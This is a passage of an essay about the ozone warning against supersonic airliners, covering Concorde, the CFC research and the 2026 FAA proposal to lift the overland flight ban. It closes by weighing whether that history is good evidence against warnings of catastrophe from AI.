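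Ozone was a much stronger objection by December 1972, when Congress held another hearing on the SST amid talk of a revival. Johnston's paper had been in print for 16 months, and a National Academy of Sciences panel had judged it credible. CIAP still had two years to run, which gave opponents a good reason to delay any commitment to production. No revived programme came to a vote, but the aircraft was also no quieter or cheaper than before, so there is no way to tell how much of the reluctance was due to ozone.

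### Why Concorde remained a small fleet

Airlines had reserved 115 American supersonic airliners and 74 Concordes when Congress cancelled the American aircraft. Pan American and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, and nearly all the other airlines followed. Only the state airlines of Britain and France bought Concorde, at prices far below the cost of production, and 14 entered service from 1976.

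Fuel was the main difficulty. Supersonic flight takes about five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight, which left little room for passengers and cargo. They made up about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for a 747. Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 to buy and operate, but could carry only about a quarter as many passengers. The oil crisis that began in late 1973 then raised the price of fuel.

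Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic with 2% less range, and Pacific routes needed about twice the range it had. London to New York was the only profitable route. British Airways' Concordes flew an average of 2.6 hours a day, although planners had expected 7.5. In 1979 the British and French governments gave up trying to sell the aircraft and closed the production lines.

A ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) dates the final rule to 28 March 1973 and states that its purpose was protection from sonic booms. Ozone is an unlikely motive, because the agency first proposed a sonic boom rule on 16 April 1970, before Train's testimony and almost a year before the Boulder meeting. Pan American and TWA withdrew two months before the final rule, but they had good reason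 to expect it by then.

On 4 February 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman approved a 16-month trial of up to four Concorde flights a day to New York and two to Washington, despite objections that included possible harm to ozone. In May the United States, Britain and France signed an agreement to monitor the stratosphere. Concorde's arrival in New York was delayed because the airport authority at first refused to let it land over noise.

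The Concorde fleet was small enough to make this a reasonable course. Fourteen Concordes flying 2.6 hours a day would spend a total of about 36 hours a day in the air, or 1% of the 3,500 hours planned for 500 SSTs. If each Concorde emitted as much as an American SST, ozone loss grew in proportion to flying time, and Johnston's central estimate of 13% was correct, the fleet would have removed about 0.13% of the world's ozone. The true figure must be lower, because Concorde's engines burned much less fuel than the American aircraft's would have, and current models give far smaller losses. Johnston and colleagues likewise judged the 13 Concordes flying in 1991 too few to have a global effect.

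### Research, law and the case against CFCs

The ozone warning had a quick, well-documented effect on research. On 21 September 1971, less than seven weeks after Johnston's paper appeared, the *Congressional Record* carried a Senate bill, the Stratospheric Protection Act, proposing a federal research programme that would report to Congress within two years. Congress ordered the CIAP study that autumn.

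Research continued after CIAP ended. In June 1975 Congress directed NASA to study the upper atmosphere. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 then required research and monitoring to maintain the "chemical and physical integrity of the Earth's upper atmosphere", as quoted by Johnston and colleagues. The amendments also let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any activity that it could reasonably expect to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health, without waiting for proof that the harm had happened.

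By 1977, however, aircraft were no longer the main reason for such a law. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would break them apart and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle of the same form as the one involving nitrogen oxides:

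Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Rowland started from measurements of the gases in ordinary air, so the SST debate did not lead him and Molina to CFCs. But because of the debate, other scientists could assess their claim quickly. Before publishing, the two men took their result to Johnston, who told them that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had already identified the chlorine cycle while studying other sources of chlorine, including exhaust from the planned space shuttle. Modellers could also use CIAP's measurements and reaction rates for chlorine. After NASA took over the field in 1976, its work on the stratosphere focused heavily on chlorine.

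Research on aircraft almost stopped for more than a decade. When NASA and the manufacturers studied another supersonic airliner in the late 1980s, the companies said they would not go ahead without satisfactory answers on ozone, economics, noise, and materials and fuels for high temperatures. Later work suggested that they could deal with the ozone problem, but NASA's programme ended in 1999 because the design could not meet the noise limits it would probably face and struggled to match the costs of subsonic aircraft.

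### The 2026 proposal to lift the overland ban

An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban, and on 30 June 2026 the agency announced a proposed rule to replace it with a noise standard. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if the boom at the ground did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the average in the Oklahoma City tests. The FAA expects the first operators to use Mach cutoff, which means flying at a speed and height at which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground.

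The FAA does not mention ozone in its explanation of the proposed rule. It exempts the proposal from a full environmental review because it "does not anticipate any environmental impacts". This is defensible for the next few years, because the FAA expects only five operators to seek approval in the five years that its analysis covers, and none in the first two. Mach cutoff also works only below a maximum speed that depends on the weather, and slower supersonic aircraft usually cruise lower, where their exhaust does less damage to ozone.

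The exemption is harder to defend if the rule helps create a new supersonic industry, as intended. Aircraft that can use overland routes should sell in larger numbers, and they could fly faster and higher over the ocean. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that Boom Supersonic already has orders from American, United and Japan Airlines. The legal authority the FAA cites covers aircraft noise and sonic boom, so an assessment of a large fleet's effect on ozone would probably have to come from elsewhere.

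The FAA published the proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), a law firm's briefing, said that environmental groups and noise campaigners were already signalling opposition. In August Congress was considering a Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA planned to propose a second rule, on take-off and landing noise, later in the year. Walsh's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (2026) reports that the agency aims to complete both rules by mid-2027.

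## Is the case good evidence against warnings of catastrophe from AI?

The SST case is weak evidence against warnings of catastrophe from AI. Johnston's estimate was probably more than ten times too high, which is a fair reason to distrust the first numbers in any such warning. But nobody built the fleet, so the absence of a disaster is not evidence either way about whether the danger was real. In 1987 a prominent physicist used the case to cast doubt on a later warning about CFCs, which turned out to be right.

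### The argument from past false alarms

Some people warn that advanced AI could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. A common reply is that experts have often wrongly predicted disaster from new technology, so a new prediction deserves little belief before anyone looks at its details. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes fear of AI as the latest of many panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His examples include a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people. Lewis thinks rules based on such fears would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

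In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Jeffrey Miron makes a milder version of the argument. He recalls that people in the 1960s expected automation to cause mass unemployment, but new industries emerged instead. He grants that this time could be different, but writes that "we would bet against it".

The fullest version of this argument is Ben Landau-Taylor's 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. It traces popular fears from the aftermath of the First World War through nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI, and finds a common pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on weaker grounds, that this will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years the public loses interest. Landau-Taylor wants people to judge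 each prediction on its technical merits and to insist on an argument with no missing steps, and he does not conclude that AI is safe.

The ozone warning fits part of this pattern. The abstract of Johnston's paper made a worst-case local loss look general, and *Time* later added a risk of blindness. But the warning lacked the gap between what is possible in principle and what will happen soon, which Landau-Taylor considers typical. Johnston based his calculations on the fuel consumption of a fleet that the government expected by 1990.

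Supporters of the SST used the same argument at the time, but which warnings count as false alarms depends heavily on who makes the list. The defender quoted at the start of *The Supersonic Transport* counted opposition to the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini and to the hydrogen bomb among the earlier scares, while Lewis treats nuclear war as the one technological danger that could have destroyed societies.

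Neither Lewis nor Landau-Taylor mentions the SST, and the case also seems to be missing from published arguments about AI on the other side. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks for lessons for AI in dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft but not supersonic airliners. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed policy on other technologies, includes the ozone hole but not the SST. Applying the case to AI is therefore an inference from the general argument.

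### Singer's use of the case against the CFC warning

The physicist S. Fred Singer had headed a government committee on the SST's environmental effects in 1970 and 1971. In April 1987 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that a new ozone scare "could be just as misleading" as the one that had led Congress to cancel the SST (Singer 1987, *Ozone Scare Generates Much Heat, Little Light*). Suspicion had moved from water vapour to nitrogen oxides, he wrote, which on current knowledge would destroy a modest amount of ozone in the upper stratosphere and add some lower down. "So much for the accuracy of predictions," he concluded. He added that the National Academy of Sciences had reduced its projections of ozone loss from CFCs from 18% in 1979 to 7% in 1982 and about 3% in 1984.

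Singer's account of the SST was partly wrong. Congress cancelled the aircraft mainly for reasons other than ozone. Resources' *Flying High into Global Problems*, written soon after the Senate vote of December 1970, reports that noise and doubtful economics dominated the debate, and that possible effects on climate gave opponents "added ammunition". After a few years of showing a net gain in ozone, the main estimates for a large fleet at 20 km again showed a net loss by 1987.

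The CFC warning was correct. Aircraft measurements showed that ozone loss around Antarctica was widespread and associated with CFCs, as AI Impacts recounts, and later in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases out. Earlier models had left out the reactions on particles that release active chlorine and turn NOx into nitric acid, which probably led them to overstate the danger from aircraft and understate the danger from CFCs. Singer could not have learned from the SST case whether the CFC estimates were too high or too low.

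Some of his caution was reasonable. He wrote that scientists could not yet fully explain the Antarctic losses, and that those losses could not account for melanoma in the United States. In *Methane Regulation* (American Thinker, 2015), he still called the campaign against CFCs hype, but he credited the SST dispute with making available the federal research money that led to the discovery about CFCs.

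The false alarm over supersonic airliners was a bad reason to dismiss the warning about CFCs, but one bad use of an argument does not refute it. Still, the two cases were unusually similar. Both warnings concerned the same layer of the atmosphere and the same form of catalytic cycle, and many of the same scientists worked on both. If a past false alarm can ever be a guide to a new warning, it should have been one here.

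### What a list of failed warnings can prove

Someone who sets out to find ten failed warnings will find them whether 10% or 90% of all warnings fail. Measuring how often warnings are wrong also requires counting those that came true. A policymaker also needs to know how often experts gave false reassurance. SCEP and the Boulder panel both did so in the SST debate when they wrongly dismissed NOx.

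A sceptic can answer that Park and London's reassuring estimate of 1.8% was still closer than Johnston's 13% to the modern figure of 0.74%. They were lucky, since their estimate came from a faulty rate coefficient and a different assumed increase in NOx. Still, a person who knew no chemistry and bet on a small effect would have done well, and Miron recommends this kind of bet.

The absence of a disaster counts against a warning only if people remained exposed to the danger. Hansen and Tickner describe such a case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. In 1976 the United States government planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. Only 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. The other 160 million were unprotected, so the absence of an epidemic showed that the forecast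 was wrong. Johnston predicted what would happen if airlines flew 500 SSTs, which they never did, so the absence of a disaster did not test his forecast.

People also prevented some predicted disasters. Landau-Taylor himself, writing about pollution in Palladium, says that most wealthy countries mandated filters and waste treatment in the 1970s, and that industry replaced CFCs. He takes this as evidence that industrial society can solve such problems, but it doesn't show that the problems were imaginary.

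Another reply is that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any survivor would see a history without one. This reply doesn't apply to the SST case, because its best-known forecast of harm was McDonald's 10,000 skin cancers, and people would have survived to record them. For the same reason, the case belongs with ordinary environmental warnings and is little evidence for or against claims that everyone will die.

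### How to count the SST warning

Some people who worry about AI have proposed a dataset of past warnings about technology that would record whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology. The closest existing work is Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 cases, mostly in health and the environment, that critics had called overreactions. They judged 28 to be real risks and 32 to be undecided. In 11 cases no regulator had acted, in seven the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and six were trade-offs between risks. Only four were false positives: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

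Hansen and Tickner's list includes destruction of the ozone layer, as a real risk, but not the SST. They count a warning as a false positive only if a regulator acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gives at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. The SST would fail the first condition, since the ozone warning led to research, which they do not count as regulation, and the overland ban was about sonic booms. They would probably call it an unregulated alarm, a label they also allow for the unofficial halt in American nuclear construction.

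That answers a question about regulation. Someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong could classify the SST in four other ways, some of which change the rate of false alarms. The table classifies the SST within two lists. One adds it to Hansen and Tickner's settled cases (28 real risks and four false positives), and the other contains only two ozone warnings, the SST and CFCs.

| Classification of the SST warning | False alarms among settled cases | False alarms among ozone warnings |
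|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 5 of 33 (15%) | 1 of 2 |
| Averted harm | 4 of 33 (12%) | 0 of 2 |
| Exaggerated but real effect | 4 of 33 (12%) | 0 of 2 |
| Untested conditional forecast (left out) | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 0 of 1 |

The choice can move the rate from zero to a half in a short list, though it hardly matters in a long one. Most versions of the argument use short lists. CSIS, for example, names fewer than ten panics.

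The rate of false alarms depends much more on how they are defined than on any one case. Hansen and Tickner's four false positives are 4.5% of all 88 cases and 12.5% of the settled ones. Their 11 unregulated alarms include the supposed links between coffee and pancreatic cancer and between the MMR vaccine and autism, which most people would call false alarms. If all 11 count as false, the rate is 15 of 43, or 35%. If the 32 undecided cases also prove groundless, it is 47 of 75, or 63%.

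Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the review found so few false alarms because it labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious upper limits as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But they started from lists by critics of regulation, which should contain an unusually high share of false alarms.

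Johnston's calculation is best labeled an "exaggerated but real effect", though that judgment rests on models of a fleet that never flew. Calling it a "false alarm" would leave out the ozone loss that those models still predict. Calling it "averted harm" would give the warning too much credit, because Boeing no longer planned to produce the aircraft. Calling it "untested" would be accurate but would leave out 50 years of later research.

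The CSIS list includes a similar case, a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. Lewis gives the toll of Covid-19 as seven million and counts the prediction as a panic that proved wrong, although it got the kind of disaster right and overestimated only its size.

The health claims should be judged separately. AI Impacts quotes a United Nations estimate that a 10% fall in ozone would cause 300,000 additional non-melanoma skin cancers and 4,500 additional melanomas. If the harm is proportional to the loss, a 0.74% fall would cause about 22,000 non-melanoma cancers and 330 melanomas. McDonald's figure of 10,000 may refer to a different population and period, and he was worried about water vapour, but the figure does not look absurd.

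In American Thinker, Singer made the harm sound smaller by comparing the extra ultraviolet light from 500 SSTs to the increase from moving about 100 km south, from Washington to Richmond. His comparison and McDonald's estimate of cancers can both be fair, because a risk that one person would hardly notice can still cause thousands of cancers across a large population. The warning would look like a large exaggeration in a dataset that recorded Johnston's percentage, but might look like a reasonable guess in one that recorded McDonald's estimate.

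### How warnings about AI differ

Johnston was a university chemist with no stake in the aircraft, and he had to overcome official reassurance. By contrast, some warnings about AI come from its developers, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Lewis suspects that companies use apocalyptic talk to gain attention. A developer would give better evidence of sincerity by slowing its own work, because delay costs money. But sincerity does not guarantee accuracy. Johnston was sincere, and his estimate was still far too high.

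Scientists could check each step of the ozone warning separately, from fuel consumption to reaction rates. Researchers can test how current AI systems behave, but they have no accepted way to calculate the probability of catastrophe from those tests. Landau-Taylor complains in Palladium that elaborate forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive rest on assumptions with no proven link to the outcome.

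Sceptics can best use the SST case to question agreement among experts. Modellers in the mid-1970s used much the same reaction rates and largely agreed on the ozone loss, but their estimates were probably all far too high. Agreement among AI experts who share the same assumptions should therefore carry limited weight, and exact probabilities of doom should carry even less. But this is a reason for wider uncertainty, not for assuming that the danger is small, since the CFC estimates were too low.

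AI is also already in wide use, whereas a large SST fleet never flew. Events can therefore test warnings about current models, and warnings that prove wrong should count against the people who made them. Warnings about much more capable systems remain conditional until somebody builds those systems. Years of harmless use of weaker models are little evidence about how dangerous those systems would be, just as flying 14 Concordes gave little evidence about what 500 SSTs would do to the ozone layer.

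Landau-Taylor fairly complains that careful forecasters describe only possible scenarios, so events never prove them wrong. Johnston avoided this problem by publishing his fleet size, fuel consumption and emission index, which let later scientists recalculate his forecast even though no such fleet was built. People who warn about AI could likewise state which capabilities and safeguards they assume.

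Warnings about AI are less likely to stay untested than the SST warning was. A Verfassungsblog article lists features that made it easier to abandon technologies, including long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, and control by a single institution. The SST had both, and Congress could end the program with a vote. Maas finds these features weaker or absent in AI.

Waiting for better evidence on ozone did little harm, because Congress had already ended the American programme for other reasons, and Concorde's losses suggest that airlines missed no great opportunity. Delaying AI could mean giving up more, since Lewis expects it to bring new wealth and leisure.

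The Boulder meeting is the most useful part of the case for people who worry about AI. Official experts dismissed a real mechanism partly because of one wrong number, and a chemist who knew the reaction found the mistake. Research then had time to improve the estimates before anyone had to decide on a large fleet. Even a bad decision would have been largely reversible, since most of the exhaust would have left the stratosphere within a few years of grounding the aircraft. People who fear losing control of AI expect the loss to be permanent. If they are right, checking the danger beforehand is more important for AI than it was for the SST.
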